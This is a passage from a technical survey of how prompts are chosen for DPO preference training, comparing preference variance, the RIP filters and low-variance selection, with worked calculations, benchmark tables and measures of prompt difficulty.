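Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. In a repeat with Pythia-1B, its correlation with the rise in the true reward was only 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with that rise, at 0.94 for the larger model and 0.89 for the smaller. Only a handful of reward models were tested, but the results make sense because wide spread speeds up training whether or not the scores are right. In a separate experiment with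 publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

None of these experiments selected prompts. Razin and colleagues name data selection as a possible use of their results and leave it to others.

### Preference variance

Preference variance (PVar) adapts reward variance to preference labels. It replaces each difference in score with the Bradley–Terry probability that one response beats the other:

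PVar(x) = Var[σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

The variance is taken over pairs of responses that the policy generates for prompt x. Each pair counts in both orders, so the average probability is always 0.5.

Suppose three responses score 0, 0 and 2. They form six ordered pairs. The preference probability is 0.5 in the two pairs with equal scores and either 0.881 or 0.119 in the other four, which is 0.381 away from the average. PVar is therefore 4/6 × 0.381², or about 0.097. If the scores are 0, 0 and 20, the four unequal pairs have probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and PVar rises to about 0.167. The ordinary variance of the scores grows a hundredfold, from 0.89 to 89, but PVar grows much less because the logistic function is nearly flat at a difference of 20.

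PVar can't exceed 0.25, and it gets close only if one response is clearly better than the other in nearly every pair. If a question's right answers are all equally good and its wrong answers all equally bad, two independently drawn responses will be equal in quality at least half the time, so PVar can't exceed 0.125. Ranking a mixed pool by PVar may therefore favor open-ended requests over questions with a single correct answer.

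PVar is high when responses differ in quality and the reward model is confident about which is better. The name can suggest disagreement between people, and the researchers who proposed selecting prompts by PVar write that high-PVar prompts often reflect it, but the formula implies nearly the reverse. If people split evenly over every pair of names for a grey cat, every probability is 0.5 and PVar is zero, however varied the names are.

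This is also why PVar serves a different purpose from BALD or D-optimal design. A label on a high-PVar prompt will often confirm what the reward model already predicts, so it does little to improve the reward model. Any value the label has comes from changing the policy.

### A ceiling on the DPO gradient

The theoretical case for PVar is a bound on the gradient of the DPO loss for one prompt:

‖∇L(x)‖ ≤ C · PVar(x)^(1/3), where C = 8βLγ

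Here PVar uses the policy's implicit rewards, L in the constant is the maximum response length, and γ is again the model's sensitivity to its parameters. Because of the cube root, an eightfold drop in PVar, from 0.2 to 0.025, only halves the bound on the gradient.

The proof adapts the 2023 argument about reward spread. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of log π for the chosen and rejected responses, and let p be the implicit probability that the chosen response wins. The gradient for the prompt is the average of −β(1 − p)(g₁ − g₂) over pairs of responses. The proof assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the policy.

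It then sets a threshold c and separates out the pairs in which p differs from 1/2 by more than c. Resetting p to 1/2 for those pairs puts 1 − p within c of 1/2 for every pair. The constant 1/2 contributes nothing because g₁ and g₂ have the same average and cancel. The remainder is at most 4βLγ · c.

Resetting p introduces an error only for the outlying pairs. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. Here it implies that the outlying pairs make up at most PVar/c² of all pairs, so the error is at most 4βLγ · PVar/c². Adding the two parts and setting c to (2 · PVar)^(1/3), which minimizes the sum, gives a constant of about 7.56, and the proof rounds this up to 8.

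### What the proof assumes about labels

The theorem sets an upper limit on the gradient, so a high PVar doesn't guarantee a large one. A more serious problem is that every implicit reward is zero at the start of DPO training, so p is 1/2 for every pair and PVar is zero for every prompt. According to the theorem, every gradient would then be zero too, and DPO could never begin to learn.

DPO does learn, so the theorem can't describe training on real labels. Its proof wrongly treats the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws. An annotator chooses the better response, so chosen responses differ systematically from rejected ones. The proof's assumption in effect makes each label random, and with random labels the first gradients would cancel out.

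The calculation is easy to redo with real labels. Let y₁ and y₂ now be any two responses from the policy, with annotators preferring y₁ with probability q, while the policy's implicit rewards give it probability p. Averaged over the two possible labels, the gradient for the pair is

−β(q − p)(g₁ − g₂)

The policy has something to learn from the pair when q and p differ. At the start of training p is 1/2, so the gradient depends on how far q is from 1/2, and the average of (q − 1/2)² over pairs is the PVar of the annotators' own preferences. This gives a valid ceiling on the gradient at that point, 4βLγ times the square root of that PVar. If people are indifferent between all the responses to a prompt, the average gradient is zero, as the argument for PVar predicts. Later, as p approaches q, the gradient shrinks towards zero even though the PVar of the implicit rewards may be high.

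Nobody knows the annotators' probabilities before labelling, so one has to compute PVar from an existing reward model and the initial policy. A second theorem covers this offline version by adding an error term to PVar inside the cube root. The error term includes twice the largest difference between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score over all possible responses. The implicit reward starts at zero, so if any possible response has a score of 2 or −2, the error term is at least 4. PVar is at most 0.25, so with an error term of 4, moving from the lowest possible PVar to the highest raises the ceiling by about 2%. The second theorem also builds on the first, so it has the same problem with labels.

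### Training on the top half

The case for selecting prompts by PVar therefore rests on experiments. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and ranked the prompts by PVar. They then ran DPO on the top half, the bottom half or a random half, using the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

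| Policy and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 32.2 | 34.9 / 31.0 | 34.8 / 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 30.0 | 33.6 / 28.8 | 32.9 / 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 19.6 | 31.0 / 17.7 | 30.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 20.4 | 29.1 / 18.0 | 28.2 / 16.7 |

The top half beat the random half in all four comparisons on both benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. It won all of them again with β lowered from 0.1 to 0.01. Standard errors are typically 1 to 2 points, so most of the individual differences could be noise. But the consistency makes pure chance an unlikely explanation, although the comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and prompts.

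Training on the low-PVar half of UltraFeedback gave the model most of the improvement that the high-PVar half did. Before DPO, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 24.8%. Training on the low-PVar half raised it by 10.0 points, and training on the high-PVar half raised it by 11.4. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 9.4 and 10.9 points. The low-PVar half may contain many prompts with a moderate spread, so these results do not rule out a benefit from dropping the few with almost none.

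The training loss also fell faster and further on the top half. But each model's loss was measured on its own training pairs, so the curves may only show that high-PVar pairs are easier to fit.

Their gradient theory doesn't explain the gains in this experiment either. At the start of DPO every pair has a weight of 0.5, no matter how much higher the chosen response scored than the rejected one. A more ordinary explanation is that high-PVar prompts also supply pairs with wider reward gaps. If the best and worst of five responses have very different scores, the reward model is less likely to have ranked them wrongly, so the policy trains on cleaner labels. Testing this would require prompts with different PVar but the same reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

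Dropping half the prompts this way saved only training time, not labels, because the reward model first had to score all five responses to every prompt.

### PVar against the reward gap

The reward gap between the best and worst responses is a simpler measure of spread, and eva, a method for writing new prompts, uses it to choose which prompts to build on. The gap depends on only two responses, so a single outlier can make it large. Five responses scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 have a gap of 8 and a PVar of about 0.10. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have half the gap but a higher PVar, about 0.13.

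The researchers compared the two measures on prompts from HH-RLHF and WebGPT, a dataset of questions that need factual answers from the web. They used Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to select the prompts, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the top half by each measure. PVar did better in all six settings, by 0.4 to 2.1 points in length-controlled win rate and by 1.0 to 2.0 points in uncorrected win rate.

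Selecting by the gap favors wide gaps by design and gave worse results, which is some evidence that wide gaps alone don't explain PVar's advantage. The result may instead mean that very wide gaps are harmful. He et al. and the paper introducing the RIP filter both found that prompts with a narrow spread train better policies.

The results do not support the researchers' further conclusion that PVar's advantage over the gap grows when the reward model is small and less reliable. Averaged over the two datasets, the advantage in length-controlled win rate was 0.5 points with the largest reward model, 1.9 with the middle one and 1.0 with the smallest. The advantage in uncorrected win rate was lowest with the smallest model. The results do suggest that a small reward model may be good enough for ranking prompts, as scores after selection with the 1-billion-parameter model were about as high as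 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

### A tenth of UltraFeedback

The researchers also tested a much smaller selection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar, using the dataset's existing preference labels, and compared it with the same model trained on all the prompts. They tested the full-data model every 2,000 steps and recorded its best result, which it reached about 64% of the way through the data.

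| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% by PVar | 37.0 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| All prompts, best result | 36.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| All prompts, final result | 36.4 | 32.5 | 28.8 |

The 0.5-point lead in uncorrected win rate is smaller than the standard error, and the 1.8-point lead after length correction is not much larger than it. Matching the full dataset with a tenth of the prompts would still save considerable labeling. But the comparison doesn't include a random 10%, so it can't show that PVar was responsible. *Olmo 3* found that adding preference pairs can stop helping or lower scores, so a random tenth of UltraFeedback might have matched the whole dataset too.

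These labels came from GPT-4, though the researchers describe them as human annotations and conclude that PVar can greatly reduce annotation costs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, *UltraFeedback*, to avoid the cost of human annotators. They took about 64,000 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 respond to each, and asked GPT-4 to score the responses. Human labels are often less consistent, and this experiment did not test PVar with them.

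This experiment is in one respect a better test of selection before labelling than the experiments with half the prompts. PVar came from new responses and a separate reward model, while the labelled responses came from other models, so choosing a prompt for its PVar did not automatically select a labelled pair with a wide gap. Because the labelled responses came from other models, the original argument that the policy learns by comparing its own responses does not directly apply. If PVar helped, it must have measured something about the prompts that also held for other models' responses.

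To rank roughly 60,000 prompts using five responses each, the developer must generate and score about 300,000 responses to avoid labelling 54,000 prompts. This would cost much less than having humans label those prompts, but it could cost more than having a model label them.

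## Wide reward spread as a sign that a prompt is faulty

A wide reward spread can also be a reason to drop a prompt. Suppose someone pastes a page of a film script into a chatbot without saying what they want. The model has to guess whether the person wants the next scene, a summary or a spelling check. Its guess varies between responses, some guesses score well and others badly, and the resulting preference pair mostly teaches the model which guess the reward model scores higher. If many prompts with a wide reward spread are like this one, selecting for high PVar fills the training set with low-quality pairs.

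Two groups have tested versions of this argument, and both trained better policies on prompts with a narrow spread. Their results seem to contradict *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposed PVar and got better policies from prompts with a wide spread.

### RIP's three filters

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, start from two hypotheses: that bad prompts produce worse responses, and that they produce more varied ones. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), has the policy write many responses to each prompt. A reward model scores them, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, y⁺, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, y⁻. RIP keeps the prompt x only if

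r(x, y⁻) ≥ a, length(y⁻) ≥ b, and r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ≤ c

Yu and colleagues tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each quantity, and their best model used the median for all three. With ArmoRM as the reward model, the rejected response had to score at least 0.126 and have a length of at least 1,878 (presumably characters), and the gap could be at most 0.042. The inequality sign for the gap is reversed in their table of thresholds.

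A prompt whose responses score between 0.13 and 0.17 passes the two score filters, but one whose responses score between 0.13 and 0.18 fails, even though its worst response is just as good and its best is better. The gap filter can therefore reject a prompt because one of its responses is excellent.

The length filter has a similar weakness. One cluster contained 646 clear requests for a very short reply to a chat message. RIP removed most of them because the replies were short, even though the rejected replies scored above average. Other clusters fit the hypotheses better, such as 804 pieces of film script and 279 story excerpts, nearly all of which contained no request.

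### Results on WildChat

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues took opening messages from the WildChat logs and removed non-English messages and about 70,000 copies of a template for writing image-generator prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 remaining prompts, and ArmoRM scored them. The researchers then used DPO to train the same Llama model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt that passed the filters.

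The table compares RIP with other ways of choosing from the same 20,000 prompts. WildBench is a benchmark of 1,024 difficult user requests, and a judge model scores the responses using checklists. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
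| Judged useful from the prompt alone | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Scored highly from the prompt alone | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| At least two topic or task tags | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| Greatest variety of tags | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Similar wording in the two responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP without the gap filter | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

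RIP discarded 77% of the prompts and raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.4 points. It also beat unfiltered sets of the same size, so having fewer prompts doesn't explain the gain. The average AlpacaEval answer became slightly shorter, which rules out longer answers as the explanation. Enlarging the filtered set from 4,538 prompts to 20,000 added less than a point.

AlpacaEval is the only one of the three benchmarks where RIP clearly beat selection by a large Llama model that never sees a response. On Arena-Hard, training on the prompts that the Llama model judged useful scored within 1.1 points of RIP, and the confidence intervals are nearly two points either way. On WildBench, choosing prompts by the same model's numerical scores worked almost as well as RIP. Nearly every method beat training on the full set on those two benchmarks.

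The benefit also depends on which model scores the responses. When the large Llama model replaced ArmoRM as the scorer, RIP raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 40.1% to 44.3% and the other two scores by 1.4 points each.

### A larger model and human ratings

RIP worked at least as well with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Filtering 40,000 WildChat prompts, with 32 responses each, down to 17,725 raised the length-controlled win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%. The Arena-Hard score rose from 70.5 to 82.9 and the WildBench score from 55.3 to 58.8.

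Yu and colleagues also trained the 70B model on prompts filtered using the 8B model's responses. It scored 64.5% on AlpacaEval and 76.7 on Arena-Hard, keeping most of the AlpacaEval gain and half of the Arena-Hard gain. The filters must therefore detect something that isn't specific to one model. That may not be a fault in the prompt, because both models belong to the Llama family and ArmoRM scored the responses of both.

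RIP was tested with human ratings on HelpSteer2, which has 10,161 prompts, each with two responses from a pool of ten models. RIP kept half of the prompts, and the win rate rose from 25.2% to 34.6%, compared with 27.8% when a judge that saw only the prompts did the filtering. Arena-Hard rose from 26.8 to 35.0 and WildBench from 37.1 to 39.5. But the best filter on this dataset used only the length of the rejected response, which had to be at least 1,303. The experiment supports RIP as a procedure but provides almost no evidence about reward spread.

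### How much the gap filter adds

On WildChat, too, the gap filter adds little once the other two filters are in place. It raised AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate from 57.1% to 57.8%, the Arena-Hard score by 0.8 points and the WildBench score by 0.1. The AlpacaEval win rate without length control rose more, from 52.9% to 57.2%.

Used alone, it has a clearer effect. Yu and colleagues tested single filters by the average ArmoRM score of the trained policy's responses to 470 validation prompts:

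| Prompts used | Validation score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1831 |
| Widest half by reward gap | 0.1799 |
| Narrowest half by reward gap | 0.1854 |
| Top 40% by length of rejected response | 0.1859 |
| Top 40% by score of rejected response | 0.1880 |
| All three RIP filters | 0.1898 |

The half of the prompts with the widest reward gaps did worse than the full set, which is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found with PVar. However, the score of the rejected response alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of RIP's improvement. Because a low-scoring rejected response also widens the gap, much of the apparent harm from wide gaps could come from low-scoring rejected responses.

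### Low variance across different models

He et al. also prefer prompts with a narrow spread, but for another reason. They argue that the policy has to learn fine distinctions when several models do about equally well on a prompt, whereas it only needs to spot obvious errors when the scores vary widely.

They collected five responses to each prompt from different models and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score each response from 0 to 9. They then split the prompts into three groups by score variance (up to 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, and above 3) and used each group to train an 8B model that had previously had only supervised tuning. The low-variance group gave the best results, beating higher-variance prompts by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. It also beat prompts that two judge models had both rated excellent, by an average of 2.2 points. With a Qwen model as the scorer, the low-variance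 group again did best on every benchmark except Eurus, a collection of coding, mathematics and reasoning tests.

In a final experiment, the researchers added their improvements one at a time while keeping the dataset at 14,000 pairs. MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test scored out of 10, is rescaled to 100 points in the average to match the other benchmarks. LiveBench has questions with checkable answers.

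| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench | Eurus | LiveBench | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 6.38 | 12.50 | 55.77 | 24.3 | 13.8 | 34.03 |
| Ordinary preference data | 6.51 | 25.65 | 56.81 | 24.1 | 30.2 | 40.37 |
| + responses scored singly | 6.83 | 26.47 | 57.79 | 24.4 | 33.8 | 42.15 |
| + moderate gap within pairs | 7.00 | 25.80 | 57.48 | 25.9 | 33.8 | 42.60 |
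| + higher-scoring responses | 7.13 | 29.25 | 57.96 | 25.9 | 35.4 | 43.96 |
| + policy's and other models' responses mixed | 7.04 | 31.22 | 58.11 | 26.5 | 36.8 | 44.61 |
| + low-variance prompts | 7.23 | 32.43 | 58.38 | 26.4 | 38.9 | 45.68 |

Better annotation added 1.78 points, better response pairs 2.46 and better prompts 1.07. He and colleagues changed the prompts last, when the pairs already had moderate gaps and high scores, so the gain from better prompts is unlikely to come only from avoiding pairs with large gaps. That gain might have been larger if they had changed the prompts first, since the effects of the steps probably overlap.

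Unlike RIP's gap, their variance depends partly on which models answered. Of the 17 models in the pool, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average score, at 7.13, and Phi-3-mini the lowest, at 3.59. Suppose the four highest-scoring models and Phi-3-mini all answer a prompt and each gets its average score. The variance is then about 1.9, which is too high for the low-variance group even though nothing is wrong with the prompt. If the five models for each prompt are drawn at random from the pool, Phi-3-mini will answer 29% of prompts.

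### Comparing the experiments

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Who wrote the responses | Responses per prompt | Scorer | Source of prompts | Training pairs | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo et al. | Policy | 5 | Skywork reward model | UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena | Best and worst | Wide spread |
| Yu et al., WildChat | Policy | 64, or 32 for 70B | ArmoRM | User logs, 23% rated poor | Best and worst | Good, long rejected response and narrow gap |
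| Yu et al., HelpSteer2 | Ten other models | 2 | People | Human-written prompts | The only two | Long rejected response |
| He et al. | Pool of 17 models | 5 | Llama-3.1-70B | ShareGPT conversations | Moderate gap in the final recipe | Narrow spread |

An obvious way to reconcile them is to say that spread reveals faults in a dirty pool and useful contrasts in a clean one. The results don't fit this well. Chatbot Arena prompts also come from ordinary users, yet selecting them by PVar raised AlpacaEval scores more than it did on the more carefully assembled UltraFeedback. He and colleagues, meanwhile, found that low variance was better in a set of conversations that is supposed to be high-quality. (It may be dirtier than its description. In an example they print, the assistant has answered questions about marketing with a remark about lemon juice.)

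The number of responses per prompt is another possible explanation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five responses differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 64 by about 4.7. The same prompt would therefore show about twice the gap with Yu and colleagues' 64 responses as with Guo and colleagues' five.

Pairing a prompt's best and worst responses can be harmful. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, used the same prompts throughout and increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200. With more responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct became worse when it trained on the best and worst ones. They got their best results when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the average, which added about three points for this model. Pairs with very small reward gaps did much worse still.

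RIP might therefore work by removing prompts whose pairs are too extreme. Yu and colleagues tested this by keeping all 20,000 prompts and replacing each prompt's worst response with one at the 25th percentile. The AlpacaEval win rate did not improve, at 48.2%, but Arena-Hard rose to 40.7, about half of RIP's gain, and WildBench rose to 44.5, about three-quarters of RIP's gain. They also ran RIP with 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt, and it improved the validation score each time, though by less than with 64. Extreme pairs therefore explain part of RIP's benefit, but not its AlpacaEval result.

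PVar is also less sensitive than the reward gap to a single outlying response, partly because it levels off at large score differences. This levelling-off depends on the scale of the scores. The logistic function converts a score difference of 0.042, RIP's cut-off, to a preference probability of 0.51, so raw ArmoRM scores would give almost every prompt a PVar close to zero. PVar would then rank prompts in the same order as the ordinary variance of their scores, without levelling off.

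More importantly, PVar doesn't measure how good the responses are. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same PVar as scores of 7, 8 and 9. RIP's most effective filter depends only on how good the worst response is. Wide spread may therefore help when even the worse responses are competent, and hurt when they are useless. Results on response pairs from He and colleagues agree with this. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, with similar gaps in both groups. A developer could combine the two approaches by first removing prompts with very poor rejected responses and then ranking the rest by PVar, but none of these studies tried it.

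Filtering by score is risky because scores for different prompts may not be comparable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta, where most of RIP's developers work, trains chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To find difficult prompts, the team first chose those with low average scores. Its reward model gave systematically lower scores to long conversations, so this rule selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team switched to prompts with high score variance, reasoning that difficult prompts produce responses of more varied quality. The paper gives no experiment comparing the two rules. RIP may suffer less from this problem because ArmoRM learned from comparisons and also from absolute ratings, which carry information about quality across prompts.

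### What makes up the spread

Reward spread is a total, and its parts call for different treatment. If they vary independently,

Var(score) = V(quality) + V(ambiguity) + V(models) + V(error)

V(quality) comes from real differences in how well the responses carry out the same reading of the request. V(ambiguity) comes from different readings of the request, V(models) from differences in ability between the models that wrote the responses, and V(error) from the scorer's mistakes. When only the policy writes responses, V(models) is zero. If the parts vary together, for instance because a scorer makes more mistakes on vague prompts, the formula needs extra terms.

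*p1* (2026) uses a similar split to find user prompts that show which system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) is best. It estimates how much of the variation in average reward comes from random sampling, subtracts that, and keeps the user prompts with the largest remainder. One could estimate V(models) similarly by having each model answer a prompt several times.

Four illustrative prompts show why the total is a poor guide on its own:

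| Prompt | Main source of spread | Likely result of selection | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a COBOL payroll routine into Rust; the policy succeeds half the time | Quality | PVar keeps it, RIP probably drops it | Keep |
| A page of film script with no request | Ambiguity | PVar keeps it, RIP drops it | Drop, or add a request |
| A physics question on which the reward model prefers a fluent wrong answer | Scorer error | PVar keeps it, RIP may drop it | Get a better label |
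| Translate a notice into Welsh; the policy is good at it, but one model in the pool is not | Models | Variance across models drops it | Measure again with the policy alone |

Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a prompt with high PVar, because the policy sometimes complies and sometimes refuses. Many developers would want to train on this difference, but RIP removes almost all such requests.

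### Evidence for each source

The evidence on ambiguity is weaker than RIP's benchmark results suggest. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and a large Llama model rate prompts without seeing any responses, and both models gave poor ratings to 22.9% of the prompts. The gap filter reduced that share to 17.7%. If the filter cut at the median, only about 28% of the wide-gap prompts it removed were rated poor by both models. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that wide-gap prompts are "not necessarily low-quality", and suggest that the harm comes from vagueness combined with very different responses. Filtering by the score of the rejected response worked better, reducing the share of poor prompts to 10.4%.

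It is also unclear whether the policy improved because poor prompts were removed. Keeping only the prompts that the large Llama model judged useful should have removed many of the faulty ones directly. This helped on Arena-Hard and WildBench but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 48.4% to 45.5%. The judge may have missed faults that only show up in the responses. But RIP's largest gain is at least as likely to come from the quality of the rejected responses, whatever caused that quality, as from the removal of poor prompts.

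There is direct evidence that scorer error can create wide gaps, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy's implicit rewards favored the right answer by 5.5. A rule that looks for pairs on which the policy most needs correcting would add these figures and give the pair a score of 11.7, almost seven times the average. Huang and colleagues instead use

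M = |reward model's gap| − |policy's implicit gap|

This gives the pair 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels much more often on the top tenth of pairs chosen by M than on the top tenth chosen by the other rule. M also did better than either gap alone when used to select 40% of the data for training Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Errors like this don't seem to be rare. *Less is More* (2025) found that pairs with the largest gap under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another that does about as well on a standard test. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories of the open DPO datasets examined. These results concern pairs, so they don't show how many prompts have a wide reward spread because of scorer error, or that such errors explain the disagreement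 between PVar and RIP.

Differences between the models in He and colleagues' pool may have widened the reward spread, but this is conjecture. The models' average scores make it plausible that weak models inflated the variance of many sound prompts, though the experiments did not vary the pool while selecting prompts. This effect also wouldn't explain why low-variance prompts trained better policies, since removing sound prompts at random should neither help nor hurt.

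### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would use one pool of user prompts and draw every response from a single policy. People would rate each prompt for clarity and write a clear version of every vague one. Two reward models would score 32 responses to each prompt, and people would compare the two responses used for training.

The experimenters would then train models on three sets of prompts of equal size, one with wide reward spread, one with narrow spread and one chosen at random. They would match the sets for the score and length of the rejected responses and for the gap within each pair. With 32 responses per prompt, they could often do this by choosing pairs with smaller gaps from the wide-spread prompts. Each condition would need several training runs, because many of the differences between PVar selections were only one or two points. The judge that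 evaluates the trained models should not have supplied any of the labels, and some of the test questions should have checkable answers.

Comparisons alone can't separate differences in quality from disagreement between people, so the human labels need some care. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe each response by a mean quality and a standard deviation that reflects disagreement. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the scale. They prove that asking two coarse questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, solves the problem.

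Suppose these thresholds are at 4 and 7 on some quality scale. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 16% call it good, the thresholds are one standard deviation below and above the mean. The mean is then 5.5 and the standard deviation 1.5. If the figures for a second response are 98% and 2%, its mean is the same but its standard deviation is about 0.75. People disagree less about the second response, although both are equally good on average.

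The competing explanations predict different results. If ambiguity causes the harm, prompts with a wide reward spread should train a worse policy, and using the clear versions should remove the disadvantage. If poor rejected responses cause it, the disadvantage should already be absent in the matched sets. If scorer error causes it, replacing the reward model's labels with human ones should make the wide-spread prompts useful again. If wide-spread prompts still train a better policy after matching, spread itself would be useful in a way that neither response quality nor the gap within the pair can explain.

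## Measuring how difficult a prompt is

A narrow reward spread can mean that the policy answers a prompt well every time or that it fails every time. A measure of difficulty should tell these cases apart, but researchers use "difficulty" for two properties. Complexity is how many things a prompt asks for and how much reasoning they take, and it stays the same whichever model responds. Difficulty for a policy is how often or how badly that policy fails, so it changes as the policy learns. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, argue that whether responses will differ in quality depends on the prompt and the policy together.

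Two prompts for a small policy show how far the properties can diverge. The birthday prompt is long but easy: "Write a birthday message to my colleague Priya. Mention her love of hiking, the cake at 3 pm and the card we all signed. Use British spelling and a cheerful tone, stay under 100 words, open with a greeting and end with one emoji." The domino prompt is short but hard: "In how many ways can 21 dominoes cover a 6 × 7 board?" (The answer is 31,529.)

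### Measures that need only the prompt

InsTag (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measures complexity by counting a user's intentions. ChatGPT reads each message and writes short tags for what the user wants, such as "information request", without a fixed list to choose from. It produced more than 100,000 different tags for the public datasets in the study. Lu and colleagues dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, then merged variants in spelling and word form and tags with similar meanings, which left 6,587. Finally, they joined tags that nearly always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". A conversation's complexity is the number of tags it has after these steps.

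The 6,000 conversations selected from a pool of 306,044 had an average of 16.6 tags each, compared with 4.5 across the pool. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the answers in these 6,000 conversations scored 6.44 on MT-Bench. Vicuna, which was trained from the same model on about 125,000 conversations, scored 6.39.

Lu and colleagues also built ten sets of 6,000 conversations, with averages between 6.7 and 16.6 tags per conversation. Scores generally rose with the number of tags, but small differences in the count meant little. All ten sets beat a random one, but some of the gain may come from coverage, because each contained every tag in the pool while a random set contained about 72% of them. The count also covers a whole conversation, so a chat with many turns can score as complex even if each turn is simple. On preference data, the tag-based filters in RIP's comparison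 raised scores slightly on two benchmarks and lowered them on AlpacaEval.

A developer can also ask a model to rate the prompt directly. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes scoring prompts for the complexity of their context, the analysis they require and the output format they specify, then using high-scoring prompts as seeds for new ones. This takes one model call per prompt and doesn't require generating responses, but the result depends on the criteria. If a rater gives up to 5 points for each criterion, the birthday prompt might get 2 for context, 1 for analysis and 4 for format, and the domino prompt 1, 5 and 1, so both would total 7.

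### Instruction-following difficulty

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, measures how little a prompt helps a model predict a given answer. The model first trains briefly on about 1,000 varied examples so that it can follow instructions at all. It then computes its average loss per word on the answer twice, once after reading the prompt and once without it:

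IFD = loss on the answer with the prompt / loss on the answer alone

If the model's loss on the answer is 0.9 with the prompt and 1.8 without it, the IFD is 0.5, and the prompt has halved the model's uncertainty about the answer. A ratio near 1 means that the prompt gives the model almost no help. Li and colleagues discard examples above 1, because the answer probably doesn't match the prompt, and train on the highest-scoring of the rest.

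They tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the 5% of Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 instructions with answers, that had the highest IFD. Human judges preferred its responses in 49 of 100 comparisons with a model trained on the full dataset, and preferred the full-data model's in 26. But its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 36.5%, compared with 41.7% for the full-data model. Choosing examples with low IFD did worse than choosing at random.

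IFD is hard to use for choosing prompts to label because it requires an answer, and prompts in the candidate pool don't have one. The policy's own response is a poor substitute, since the policy will assign it high probability whether or not it is right. IFD also depends on the form of the answer. For the domino prompt, a bare "31,529" is nearly as hard to predict with the question as without it, but the question would make much of the wording of a worked solution predictable. Li and colleagues also report later work in which weak and strong models gave consistent IFD scores. This means a weak model can be used to reduce the compute needed, but it also suggests that IFD depends more on the text than on what a particular policy can do.

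### Measures that need the policy's responses

Comparing the policy with a stronger model gives a direct estimate of what the policy has left to learn. The 2024 collection pipeline of Hu and colleagues uses this comparison to drop prompts on which GPT-4 does only slightly better than the policy. But if both models get a hard prompt wrong, the gap between them is near zero, and the pipeline drops the prompt as though it were easy.

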